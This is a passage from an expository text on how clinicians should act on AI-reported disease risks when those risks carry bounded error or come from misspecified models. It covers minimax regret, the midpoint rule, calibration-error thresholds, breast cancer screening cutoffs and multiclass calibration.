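The Boston model ran without showing alerts to staff, which avoids a bias that may affect the larger study. Researchers identify sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, making the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the new model came into use.

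In the Boston data, the same alert also meant a different risk of sepsis depending on the patient's age. Among patients whose score reached 25, the cut-off that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, 23% of those under 34 had sepsis, compared with 14% of those over 69. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the alert would justify the response only in the younger group. The estimate for younger patients is rough, because only 54 of them developed sepsis.

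## Setting the treatment threshold when the error is bounded

When a hospital knows only that the true rate q lies within an error bound e of the reported risk r, the hard cases are those where the range from r − e to r + e includes the treatment threshold. The earlier report of 15% is a hard case because an error bound of 10 percentage points gives a range of 5% to 25%, which includes the 10% threshold.

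### The midpoint rule

The economist Charles Manski (2018), in *Credible Ecological Inference for Medical Decisions*, derives a simple rule for these cases. Call the lowest possible true rate L and the highest U, with the threshold t between them. Treating a patient instead of not treating changes the average payoff by qB − (1 − q)H, which equals (B + H)(q − t). Treating is a mistake if q is below t, and it costs most when q = L:

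maximum regret from treating = (B + H)(t − L).

Not treating is a mistake if q is above t, and it costs most when q = U:

maximum regret from not treating = (B + H)(U − t).

Treating has the lower maximum regret when t − L is less than U − t, which is the same as

(L + U)/2 > t.

A clinician who wants to minimise maximum regret therefore treats when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. In the running example, where B + H = 10 and the range is 5% to 25%, the formulas give the same maximum regrets as before, 0.5 for treating and 1.5 for not treating. The clinician treats because the midpoint, 15%, is above the 10% threshold.

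If the range extends equally far on both sides of the reported probability, its midpoint is the reported probability, and the rule leads to the same decisions as deferring. Deferring can therefore be justified without calibration. Manski objects that a statistical prediction should not be acted on merely because it is a possible value of the risk, since every other value in the range is also possible. When the error bound is symmetric, there is a further reason to act on the prediction, because it is the midpoint of the range.

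The hospital can also use the bound to calculate how much it could lose by deferring. When a report's range includes the threshold, the maximum regret per patient is (B + H)(e − |r − t|). If e is 10 percentage points, the maximum regret is 1 unit for a report of 10%, 0.5 units for a report of 15%, and zero for a report of 20% or more.

The two rules can lead to different decisions when errors are lopsided. Suppose a model never underestimates risk but overestimates it by up to 12 points. A report of 15% then means a true rate between 3% and 15%, with a midpoint of 9%. The maximum regret is 0.7 for treating and 0.5 for not treating, so the clinician should not treat. Manski gives an example in which the midpoint is higher than the reported risk. A group of women has an average breast cancer risk of 9%, and 3.4% of them drink heavily, which the standard risk calculator does not take into account.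 If heavy drinking never lowers the risk, and the other women's risk is at least 8%, then the heavy drinkers' risk is between 9% and 37%. A clinician deciding whether to treat a heavy drinker would therefore use the midpoint of 23% instead of the group average of 9%.

The same rule appears in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), where the uncertain quantity concerns the effects of a treatment.

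### Treating part of a group

So far, all patients with the same report get the same treatment. A hospital can lower its maximum regret if it is allowed to treat only a fraction f of them. In the running example, the regret is 0.5f if the true rate is 5% and 1.5(1 − f) if it is 25%. Raising f increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at f = 0.75, where both are 0.375.

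Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, proves the general result for a clinician who has no informative data beyond the range. The best fraction to treat is

f = (U − t)/(U − L),

and the maximum regret is (B + H)(U − t)(t − L)/(U − L). This is always lower than the maximum regret of treating everyone or no one, as long as the threshold is inside the range. The saving is largest when the threshold is at the midpoint. With a report of 10% and an error bound of 5 points, either uniform policy risks 0.5 units per patient, and treating half the group reduces this to 0.25.

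This protection lowers the average gain if the report is right. At a true rate of 15%, treating 75% of the group gains an average of 0.375 units per patient, compared with 0.5 for treating everyone. The hospital would also have to defend giving different care to patients it cannot tell apart. That is easiest within a randomised trial, where patients consent and their outcomes help to narrow the range. A clinician with one patient would have to decide at random whether to treat, which few patients would probably accept.

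### Worst-case payoff and the choice of zero

As explained earlier, worst-case payoff and maximum regret can favour opposite actions, and the action that worst-case payoff favours depends on what counts as zero. The table's second row adds a third scale, which counts a missed case as a loss of 9, a needless treatment as a loss of 1 and a correct decision as zero. The true rate is again between 5% and 25%.

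| Scale | Worst payoff if treating | Worst payoff if not treating | Action with the better worst case | Maximum regret: treating / not treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with no treatment | −0.5 | 0 | Do not treat | 0.5 / 1.5 |
| Losses from wrong decisions | −0.95 | −2.25 | Treat | 0.5 / 1.5 |
| All health lost | −1 | −2.5 | Treat | 0.5 / 1.5 |

Switching from the first scale to the second subtracts 9q from the payoff of both actions, which is 0.45 at a true rate of 5% and 2.25 at 25%. A high rate now gives a lower payoff than a low one under either action, so the worst case for not treating moves to the top of the range, where treatment is the better choice. Regret stays the same because the 9q cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other.

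The choice of scale can change the threshold a lot. On the first scale, a clinician who maximises the worst-case payoff treats only if the lower end of the range is above t. On the second, when t is 10%, the clinician treats if the point nine-tenths of the way up the range is above t. On the third, as Manski shows, the clinician treats if the upper end is above t. With t at 10% and an error bound of 10 points, the reported risk has to exceed 20% to justify treatment on the first scale, while any report above zero justifies it on the third. The midpoint rule gives a threshold of 10% on all three scales.

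Manski also points out that one can define the worst case over a patient's possible outcomes, ill or not ill, rather than over possible true rates. The AI's reported probability then has no effect on the decision. The worst outcome is illness, so maximising the worst-case payoff on a health scale means treating everyone. Minimising maximum regret means treating everyone if the threshold is below 50% and no one if it is above. A hospital that wants to use the AI's estimate must therefore apply its criterion to the possible true rates.

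### Which criterion suits a clinician

Treating a larger fraction of the group is better when the true rate is above the threshold and worse when it is below, so no fraction beats another in every case. We therefore cannot narrow the choice by discarding rules that are worse than some other rule whatever the true rate is. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a similar result for a wider class of problems, in which even very strange rules cannot be discarded this way.

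Economists have long criticised worst-case payoff as a criterion. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the complaint that it is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological rules, and considers minimax regret reasonable when a decision maker finds it hard to assign probabilities. For a hospital, a more serious problem with worst-case payoff seems to be that it depends on which outcome is assigned a payoff of zero. Two committees could agree on B, H and the range of true rates, and still make opposite decisions because they set zero at different outcomes.

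Worst-case payoff makes good sense in one setting, when a hospital wants to promise that using the AI will not leave patients worse off, on average, than its current practice. The hospital should then set the payoff of current practice to zero and depart from that practice only if the whole range of possible risks is on the other side of the threshold. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) lists such a rule, called "healthcare decision-making", which treats only if the lowest possible effect of treatment is positive. However, with an error bound of 10 points and no treatment as the default, the hospital would leave a patient with a reported risk of just under 20% untreated, although the true rate could be almost 30% and the regret almost 2 units.

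Some clinicians believe that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) represents this view by giving more weight to a death that treatment causes than to one it would have prevented. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so even a perfect trial leaves the number of each kind of death uncertain. The method therefore minimises the largest possible loss relative to never treating, always treating or the best possible policy. In an application to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the resulting rules varied substantially with the comparison and the weights. Limiting the worst-case share of patients harmed meant accepting a larger share whom the policy failed to save.

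A clinician can express at least part of this concern by adjusting H instead of changing the criterion. In the running example, doubling H to 2 raises the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%, so under the midpoint rule a patient with a reported probability of 15% would not be treated. Adjusting H also lets patients and colleagues see the value judgement and dispute it.

No theorem requires a clinician to minimise maximum regret. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) calls it one of several well-understood approaches, and notes that they can lead to different decisions however much data one collects. The main alternative is to assign a probability to each possible true rate. Because the payoff is linear in q, only the probability-weighted average of these rates matters, so a clinician who thinks errors in either direction equally likely will reach the same decision as under the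 midpoint rule. A clinician with good reason to expect a true rate near the bottom of the range should use that information, which the midpoint rule ignores. Manski cautions that such judgements need a credible basis, because psychologists have found that clinicians' own risk assessments can be poor. For a clinician who knows little beyond the error bound, the midpoint rule is a sensible default. It is also less pessimistic than the term "maximum regret" suggests, since Cui shows that it gives the same decision as weighting the best and worst payoffs equally.

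### When the range reaches 0 or 1

Rothblum and Yona ask which threshold on the reported risk has the lowest maximum regret over every model and every patient population consistent with the error bound. They consider two ways of measuring the error. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap between reported and true risk in any group of patients with the same report. If it is at most e, the best thresholds are as follows:

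| Treatment threshold t | Treat if the reported risk is above |
|---|---|
| Up to e/2 | 0 (treat everyone) |
| From e/2 to e | 2t − e |
| From e to 1 − e | t |
| From 1 − e to 1 − e/2 | 2t − (1 − e) |
| Above 1 − e/2 | 1 (treat no one) |

This follows from the midpoint rule because a true rate cannot be below 0 or above 1. If the reported risk r is less than the error bound e, the true rate can be anywhere from 0 to r + e. The midpoint of that range is (r + e)/2, which is above the threshold t when r is above 2t − e. With a threshold of 10% and an error bound of 15 points, the clinician should treat patients whose reported risk is above 5%. For a patient with a reported risk of 9%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 24%, so the maximum regret is 1 unit from treating and 1.4 units from not treating.

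Measuring regret against Rothblum and Yona's easier standard, the best other threshold on the same reports, gives the same result here. They prove that the worst possible model gives every patient the same report. Any threshold then treats either everyone or no one, and one of these is also the best action.

An error of up to e in the reported risk changes the treatment threshold t only if t is within e of 0 or 1. Otherwise, the true rate behind a report near t can be as far above the report as below it, so the possible harm from treating unnecessarily equals the possible harm from wrongly withholding treatment when the reported risk is t. Near 0, the true rate can be further above the report than below it, which favours treating. Near 1, it can be further below, which favours not treating.

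However, thresholds near 0 are common in medicine. Rothblum and Yona quote published values for colorectal cancer in which B is 89 and H is 1, so the threshold is about 1.1%. An error bound of 2.3 points is enough to make the rule recommend intervention for everyone, whatever the AI reports. If we treat the breast cancer guideline's cutoff of 1.66% as a threshold, 3.4 points is enough. In decisions like these, the AI's reports can affect the choice only if they are accurate to within a few percentage points.

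Thresholds near 100% apply to actions that do great harm if the prediction is wrong. Suppose the threshold is 99%, so that H is 99 times B. If the AI reports a risk of 100% and the true rate is 95%, each treatment loses, on average, four times the benefit of a correct one. Rothblum and Yona use an example like this to show that deferring can be very harmful even when the error is small. With an error bound of 5 points, their rule is to treat no one.

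The threshold stays the same away from 0% and 100% only if the error is bounded in percentage points. Suppose the true odds could be anywhere from half to double the reported odds. A report of 8.5% then means a true rate between about 4.4% and 15.7%, with a midpoint of about 10%. The threshold on the report therefore falls from 10% to about 8.5%, even though the range is well above 0. A hospital that expects errors of this form, like the intercept errors described earlier, can apply the midpoint rule directly to the range of true rates.

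### A bound on the average error

For reported risks, expected calibration error is the average gap between reported and true risk, weighted by the number of patients with each report. A bound on it is a weaker guarantee because a small group of patients can have a very large error. Rothblum and Yona find that the threshold again stays at t between e and 1 − e. Below e it becomes

1 + e − e/t,

or the lowest value on the scale if this is negative. Above 1 − e it becomes et/(1 − t), up to a maximum of 1. With t = 0.14 and e = 0.15, the clinician should treat above 13% if e limits the largest error, but above about 7.9% if e limits only the average error. With t = 0.10 and the same e, the second formula is negative, so the clinician treats practically everyone.

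The lower figure comes from balancing the losses in two extreme cases. If H is 1, a threshold of 14% makes B about 6.1. Suppose the clinician treats patients whose reported probability is above 7.9%. In the first case, about 16% of patients have reports just below 7.9% but all have the condition, while all other reports are exact. The average error is 15 points, and missing these patients causes a loss of about 1 unit per patient, averaged over the whole population. In the second case, every patient has a report just above 7.9% and none has the condition, so treating them all also causes a loss of 1 unit per patient.

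The gain from moving the threshold is small in this case. Deferring, which keeps the threshold at 14%, has a maximum regret of about 1.07 units per patient. Lowering the threshold to 7.9% would reduce that maximum by about 7%, but it would change the treatment of everyone with a report between 7.9% and 14%. The gain is larger in the earlier example, where t is 10% and the largest error is at most 15 points. There, lowering the threshold to 5% reduces the maximum regret from 1.5 to 1.

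### The test on brain-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury in two trials of the drug tirilazad. They trained a logistic regression model to predict death within six months, which occurred in 23% of cases. No clinician acted on the predictions. The researchers calculated the net benefit that different thresholds would have produced in patients held out of the training data.

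The model, trained on 80% of the patients, was well calibrated overall and had an AUROC of about 0.8. Its net benefit was higher than that of treating everyone or no one at treatment thresholds from 10% to 40%. They compared deferring to the model with using each of their two rules over 100 random splits of the data, setting e to the error measured in the test patients. The rule for average error gave a small gain, but the rule for the largest error often reduced net benefit. Few patients had high reported risks, so the measured error was large there, and the rule applied that same error to low reports, where the model was useful. They therefore used the rule for average error in the remaining tests.

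The next test varied the training data from 20% to 80% of the patients and assumed an error of 5, 10 or 20 points. With small training samples, deferring caused clinical harm, meaning a lower net benefit than the better default, and the adjusted thresholds reduced that harm. With larger samples, assuming a large error lost much of the model's benefit. These results are averages over treatment thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, which probably gives extreme thresholds more weight than they have in practice.

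In the last test, the researchers trained a model without data on which patients had suffered hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for these patients, and deferring to it caused clinical harm at some thresholds. Assuming an average error of 20 points effectively removed the harm.

Rothblum and Yona's formulas help to explain both the rule's success and its drawback. With e at 20 points, the rule treats practically everyone when the treatment threshold is below about 17% and no one when it is above about 83%. Between 20% and 80% it is identical to deferring, so it could not have reduced harm there. It therefore protected the patients with hypoxia largely by reverting to treating everyone or no one at extreme thresholds. It also gives up the model's advantage at thresholds between 10% and 17%, where the well-calibrated model had done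 better than treating everyone.

Rothblum and Yona reframed the published version of the paper around fairness, and in it they deal with such subgroup errors by assuming a bound on the error within each protected group.

A hospital that assumes too large an error can lose a lot when few patients have the condition. In the previous section's example of 1,000 patients, deferring to accurate reports gained 60 units and treating everyone lost 500. If the hospital assumes a maximum error of 20 points, the rule at that example's threshold of 10% is to treat everyone. The loss is within the guarantee of at most 1 unit of regret per patient, but a hospital that knew only 5% of its patients had the condition would never treat them all. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their thresholds suit a user who knows nothing about the model or the patients except the error bound, and suggest that even data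 without outcomes could improve the thresholds. A hospital with outcome data need not rely on the worst case alone, because *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives a formula for the regret that miscalibration actually causes.

### Softening the bound

With a reported risk of 15% and an error bound of 10 points, a true rate of 5% counts fully and a rate of 4.9% does not count at all, though no hospital's evidence is precise enough to support that distinction. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) instead gives each possible true rate a number from 0 to 1 for how seriously to take it. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. For each action, the clinician multiplies the regret at each possible rate by that rate's number, then chooses the action whose largest result is smaller.

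Suppose a hospital suspects that its model overestimates risk. When the model reports 15%, the hospital considers true rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, weighted 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Treating is a mistake only at 5%, where the weighted regret is 0.5. Not treating has a weighted regret of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at 15% and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 at 25%. Not treating therefore has the smaller maximum weighted regret, so the clinician should not treat, although they would under the ordinary midpoint rule.

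The same weighting does not work for worst-case payoff, again because of the zero point. If the hospital considers a true rate impossible and gives it a weight of 0, its weighted payoff is 0. When all payoffs are positive, that is the lowest value, so the impossible rate becomes the worst case. With regret, the same weight gives a value of 0, which means that no mistake was made, so an impossible rate can never determine the maximum regret.

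Choosing the weights takes clinical judgement, and Dominitz and Manski offer no formula. They plan to ask decision makers for such weights and study how the decision makers would use them.

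## When the prediction model has the wrong form

The rules in the previous section need an error bound, and a hospital often has none. It may know only how the developers built the model and that it is probably too simple. For example, a formula in which risk rises in a straight line with some measurement cannot describe a disease that is more common at low and high values than in between, and more data will not fix that. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rates. Dominitz and Manski, whose paper supplied the breast cancer example, calculate how much regret a clinician risks by deferring to a misspecified model.

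### Calibrated reports that leave something out

Their benchmark is the ideal choice for someone who knows the true rate for each type of patient. Patients are the same type if they share every observed characteristic, or covariate, such as age, sex and test results.

A calibrated model that gives everyone the average risk can fall well short of this benchmark. Suppose a recorded feature distinguishes the two halves of the 1,000 patients from the first section, one with a true rate of 4% and the other with 20%. A model without this feature reports a 12% risk for everyone. With a threshold of 10%, deferring means treating everyone, which gains 300 units less than treating only the higher-risk half, a regret of 0.3 units per patient. Under Rothblum and Yona's easier standard, the regret is zero, because when everyone has the same reported risk, the only alternative is to treat no one, which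 gains less.

If the hospital doesn't know the rates in the two halves, the regret could be larger. The worst case is an average close to the 10% threshold when the two rates are far apart, such as 0% and 20%. If the average is slightly above the threshold, the clinician treats everyone and loses 1 unit for each patient in the first half. If it is slightly below, the clinician treats no one and loses 1 unit for each patient in the second half. Either way, the maximum regret is about 0.5 units per patient. Treating everyone without looking at the report has a maximum regret of 1 unit per patient, so reporting only the average still halves the maximum regret.

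The loss can be almost as large when the group is small. If the feature marks 5% of patients, and all of them have the condition and no one else does, the average risk is 5% and the clinician treats no one. The loss is 9 units for each patient in the group, or 0.45 per patient overall.

Breast cancer risk models have a milder form of this weakness. The US Preventive Services Task Force (2013) judged that the models can accurately predict how many women in a study population will develop cancer, but are only modestly good at predicting which women will.

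### The right model with the wrong cutoff

When a model has the right form, its estimates approach the true rates as the amount of data grows. With unlimited data and the right threshold for each type of patient, the maximum regret from deferring is zero, whatever the benefits and harms of treatment. Researchers can then publish a model without knowing which thresholds its users will apply.

A clinician who uses the wrong cutoff can lose the benefit of a perfect model. If the right threshold is t and the clinician uses c, the maximum regret is (B + H)|c − t|. In the running example, using a cutoff of 20% instead of 10% gives a maximum regret of 1 unit per patient, the same as treating everyone without a model.

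A single cutoff can be even worse when patients differ in how much they stand to gain or lose from treatment. Dominitz and Manski measure health on a scale where B + H = 1, so a regret of 0.1 there is 1 unit in the running example. Suppose that half the patients have a threshold of 10% and half have one of 90%. With a single cutoff of 50%, even a perfect model has a maximum regret of 0.4. A hospital that ignores the model and treats everyone in the first half and no one in the second has a maximum regret of 0.1. The hospital can also keep the common cutoff and adjust the reports, adding 40 percentage points for the first half and subtracting 40 for the second. This reduces the maximum regret of a perfect model to zero.

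### The breast cancer cutoff

The American guideline on drugs to prevent breast cancer uses the same cutoff for women who differ in this way. Its latest update here, *Use of Endocrine Therapy for Breast Cancer Risk Reduction* (Visvanathan, Fabian and colleagues, 2019), keeps a five-year risk of 1.66% as the point at which doctors should discuss tamoxifen and some similar drugs with women aged 35 or over. But it also states that no single risk threshold determines when to consider these drugs, and it gives 3% as one criterion for identifying the women most likely to benefit.

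The 1.66% cutoff was the entry requirement for two large trials of the drugs. The average participant in one of them had a risk of about 4%. The cutoff therefore seems to reflect who could join a trial rather than a weighing of benefit against harm. Another American guideline uses 1.7%, and Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for that cutoff in its documentation.

The harms depend on the woman and the drug. According to *Weighing the risks and benefits of tamoxifen treatment for preventing breast cancer*, the absolute risks of endometrial cancer, stroke and blood clots from tamoxifen rise with age. A woman who has had a hysterectomy cannot get endometrial cancer. A woman who has had a blood clot should not take tamoxifen. Aromatase inhibitors, the alternative drugs, weaken bones instead. Visvanathan and colleagues consider the balance of benefit and harm less clear for women in their sixties,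 even at a breast cancer risk of 3%. They advise against offering the drugs to women of 70 or over unless the risk is about 1% a year or more and the woman is active and likely to live at least another ten years.

Suppose these considerations put one woman's own threshold at 3%, which makes B about 32 times H. If her true risk is 1.66%, treating her loses 0.45H on average, almost half the loss if she were certain never to get the disease. A better risk model would not prevent this loss, because the error is in the cutoff. The guideline allows for such differences by recommending a discussion, but software that recommended the drug to every woman above 1.66% would not.

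### Five models and four groups of patients

Dominitz and Manski could not solve the general problem with algebra, so they computed maximum regret for a small case. Patients fall into four equally large groups, numbered 0 to 3 by some covariate. The true rate in each group can be anything from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, which gives 194,481 possible patterns. For each pattern, the researchers worked out what five kinds of model would report with unlimited data:

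- the average rate, reported for everyone;
- a straight line fitted to the rates;
- a logistic curve, the S-shaped formula common in medical research;
- a yes-or-no classifier that makes as few wrong labels as possible;
- a separate rate for each group, which is the only correctly specified model.

The table gives the maximum regret from deferring to each model with the correct threshold for each group. In the "varied" columns, the thresholds for groups 0 to 3 are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. "Any" allows every pattern of true rates, while "rising" allows only those in which the rate never falls from one group to the next.

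| Model | 50%, any | 50%, rising | 80%, any | 80%, rising | Varied, any | Varied, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Logistic curve | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Separate rates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
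| Ignoring the model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row shows the lowest maximum regret a hospital can achieve with no model if it gives everyone in a group the same treatment. For rising risk, two of these figures are lower than the ones Dominitz and Manski use for comparison, because theirs assume the hospital does not know that the risk rises. With a threshold of 50%, a hospital that does know can treat only groups 2 and 3. It then cannot be wrong about both halves of the patients at once, because a high rate in group 1 implies a high rate in groups 2 and 3. This lowers its maximum regret from 0.50 to 0.25.

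If any pattern of rates is possible, deferring to a misspecified model can have higher maximum regret than ignoring it. At a threshold of 50%, all four misspecified models have lower maximum regret than ignoring the model. At 80%, the straight line has only slightly lower maximum regret, and the logistic curve has twice the maximum regret of ignoring it. With varied thresholds, none of the four does better than ignoring the model. A straight line fails, for example, when the rates are 80%, 20%, 20% and 80%, because the best-fitting line is flat at 50% and provides no more information than the average.

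Knowing that risk rises rules out such patterns, and both the straight line and the logistic curve then have lower maximum regret than ignoring the model in all three cases. How well these two models perform depends most on whether their shape suits the disease. Dominitz and Manski have no definite explanation for the logistic curve's poor result at 80%. They tried another fitting algorithm, which gave somewhat lower regret in that case but much higher regret when risk was rising.

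The classifier counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is correct only when the threshold is 50%. If the true rate is 55% in every group, it labels everyone ill. Treating them all when the threshold is 80% loses 0.25 per patient.

These figures assume the hospital applies the right threshold to each group. In the varied case, using the best single cutoff instead gives even the correct model a maximum regret of 0.28 if any pattern is possible, and 0.15 if risk is rising. Ignoring the model lowers these to 0.20 and 0.10.

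A hospital's model may also be right for some patients and a guess for the rest. Suppose a study accurately measures the rate in patients under 65, who are half of the hospital's patients, and the hospital assumes that older patients have the same rate. In the running example, if the rate is below 10% in younger patients but every older patient has the condition, deferring loses 9 units per older patient. Treating all older patients regardless of the report loses at most 1 unit each. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend the ordinary threshold for patients the data cover and the less risky default for everyone else. This assumes that the hospital knows nothing about the rate in older patients. If it can put limits on that rate, it can use the midpoint rule instead.

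### Choosing the model and the cutoff together

The best misspecified model depends on the threshold for treatment. If any pattern is possible, the classifier has the lowest maximum regret of the four at a threshold of 50%, and the average has the lowest at 80%. Researchers usually choose the model that predicts most accurately and set the threshold later. This works if the model is correctly specified, but otherwise they need to know which treatment the model will guide before they can choose one.

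The best cutoff also depends on the model. Suppose the right threshold for treatment is 50% for everyone, risk rises from group 0 to group 3, and the model reports only the average risk across the groups. Applying a 50% cutoff to that average gives a maximum regret of 0.25. Using cutoffs of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for groups 0 to 3 reduces it to 0.08, because the group number adds information that the average lacks. For example, if the average is 45%, the rate in group 3 is at least 45% and could be 100%, so treating that group is safer. The rate in group 0 is at most 45%, so that group should go untreated.

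In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* ("OOS" means "out-of-sample"), Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that accuracy on a test sample is not enough to judge a prediction method, because the test uses one set of training data and often assumes that future patients will resemble past ones. They would assess a method over all the training samples it might have received, and over all the populations that might have produced the data or might receive the predictions.

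### When a smaller sample lowers maximum regret

Dominitz and Manski repeated the calculations with samples of only 40 patients, ten from each group. For the correct model with the right thresholds, maximum regret rose from 0 to 0.04, as expected with noisier estimates. But it fell for some wrong combinations of model and threshold. With a threshold of 50% and any pattern possible, the straight line's maximum regret fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

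They explain this with a case in which the right threshold is 50%, the clinician uses a cutoff of 10%, and the true rate is 15%. With unlimited data, the estimate is always 15%, so the clinician always treats, at a loss of 0.35 per patient. With data on ten patients, the estimate is above 10% only if at least two of them are ill, which has a probability of 46%, so the expected loss falls to about 0.16. Chance variation in the sample sometimes puts the estimate at or below the cutoff, where the clinician correctly doesn't treat, and this may have an effect like deliberately treating only part of a group. This is no reason to collect less data, because correcting the model or the cutoff reduces regret much further.

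Relying on a very small sample can also be worse than ignoring it. Manski considers a clinician who has seen the outcome of one earlier patient and treats the next patient only if the earlier one was ill. When nothing else is known about the risk and the treatment threshold is 50%, this rule has a maximum regret of about 0.06, compared with 0.50 for ignoring the outcome. But if the threshold is below about 17% or above about 83%, ignoring the outcome is better. In the running example, the rule has a maximum regret of about 2 units, compared with 1 for treating everyone.

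When data are scarce, a model that is slightly too simple can be the better choice. In Manski's example, women with a bleeding disorder arrive at an emergency department, and the clinician must judge whether a bleed is critical. The threshold is 40%, the women's risk is between 20% and 60%, and the men's risk differs from it by at most 10 percentage points. With data on ten women and ten men, maximum regret is 0.040 using only the women's data and 0.041 pooling everyone equally. Giving each woman's outcome about three times the weight of each man's reduces it to 0.030. With 20 of each, equal pooling is worse than using only the women's data, at 0.033 against 0.026, because the women's data are more precise.

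### What the benchmark demands

Few clinics could calculate their regret against this benchmark. They would need the true rate for every type of patient, and 20 yes-or-no covariates define more than a million types. Dominitz and Manski think that, in general, only methods that let risk vary freely, apart from some smoothness, have a credible claim to the right form. Such methods need many patients of each type, or at least of similar types.

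A clinic would also need a threshold for each type, which depends on the benefits and harms of treatment for that type. Researchers can estimate these benefits and harms from surveys of how people value different states of health, but the estimates add a second source of error.

The clinic must also decide which patterns of true rates are possible, and the maximum regret depends heavily on that decision. With a threshold of 50%, the logistic curve's maximum regret is 0.05 if one assumes that risk rises and 0.31 if one doesn't. Even with only four groups and nine possible cutoffs for each, Dominitz and Manski needed almost 1.3 billion regret calculations per model, and they name computing time as the main barrier to studying models with many covariates.

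It is more practical to use the benchmark to check a few recorded features that might move patients across the threshold, such as age or an earlier diagnosis, and compare the true rates with and without each one. The resulting regret depends on what the clinic records. In the 12% example, regret was 0.3 units per patient only because the record contained a feature that separated the two halves. Without that feature, the same reports and treatments would have had zero regret, although the patients would have fared no better. The benchmark also leaves out anything a clinician notices but does not record, unless someone adds it to the covariates.

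## Which calibration guarantees justify taking a report at face value

Full calibration is enough to justify deferring to a model's reported risks, even though few hospitals can know the true rate for every type of patient. A hospital can come close to full calibration when the model reports the risk of a single condition, but it usually can't achieve it when the model reports probabilities for many diagnoses at once. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that still make deferring a sensible rule.

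### Why several outcomes are harder than one

Suppose a hospital rounds every reported risk to the nearest 10%. For one condition, there are 11 possible reports, from 0% to 100%. The hospital can check each report by counting how many of the patients who received it had the condition. At 100 patients per report, this takes 1,100 patients.

A choice among several treatments may depend on a list of probabilities, one for each possible diagnosis, such as the five for the patient with chest discomfort in an earlier example. If each probability is a multiple of 10% and they add up to 100%, there are 1,001 possible lists for five diagnoses and 8,008 for seven. Full calibration means that the patients who receive each list have the diagnoses in the proportions it gives. Checking this for seven diagnoses, with 100 patients per list, would require about 800,000 patients.

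Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, note that the data needed for such a check grow in proportion to the number of distinct reports. The number of distinct reports grows exponentially with the number of classes, according to *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (2025). *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) reports that earlier definitions of calibration for many classes needed exponentially many samples, were computationally intractable or gave rather weak guarantees.

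Confidence calibration is a weak guarantee that requires only that the leading diagnosis is correct as often as its probability implies. Most of the language model studies described earlier measured something like this. Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence calibration is exactly what a person needs if they either name a diagnosis or answer "I don't know", and if all wrong diagnoses are equally bad for them, but few treatment decisions meet these conditions.

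Class-wise calibration checks each disease separately, which can also fail. Take three equally large groups of patients and three diseases, A, B and C:

| Reported risks of A, B and C | True rates of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 80%, 0%, 20% |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0%, 20%, 80% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 20%, 80%, 0% |

For each disease, 40% of the patients given a 40% probability have it, as do 20% of those given a 20% probability, so the reports are calibrated for each disease separately. Suppose a patient with B gains 3 units from a drug, while a patient with A loses 1 unit and a patient with C loses 3. The reports imply that only the first group should get the drug, for an average gain of 0.2 units per patient. In fact, nobody in that group has B, and treating them causes an average loss of 1.4 units per patient.

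### The most that trusting the reports can cost

Hu and Wu measure how much payoff people can lose by deferring to reports that differ from true rates, rather than how large those differences are. For a given decision, they compare the average payoff from deferring with the average payoff to someone who has learned the true rate behind each report and acts on it. The calibration decision loss is the largest such difference over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions. The limits of 0 and 1 only set the scale. Health in the running example varies by 10 units, so a calibration decision loss of 0.02 would mean that deferring reduces average health by at most 0.2 units per patient.

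For any one decision, the loss depends heavily on the threshold. The table uses Hu and Wu's forecaster again, whose reports of 40% and 60% correspond to true rates of 20% and 80%. Half the patients receive each report, and B + H is still 10 units.

| Treatment threshold | Mistake caused by deferring | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 |
| 30% | Treating the patients with a report of 40% | 0.5 |
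| 40% | Treating the patients with a report of 40% | 1.0 |
| 50% | None | 0 |
| 70% | Not treating the patients with a report of 60% | 0.5 |
| 90% | None | 0 |

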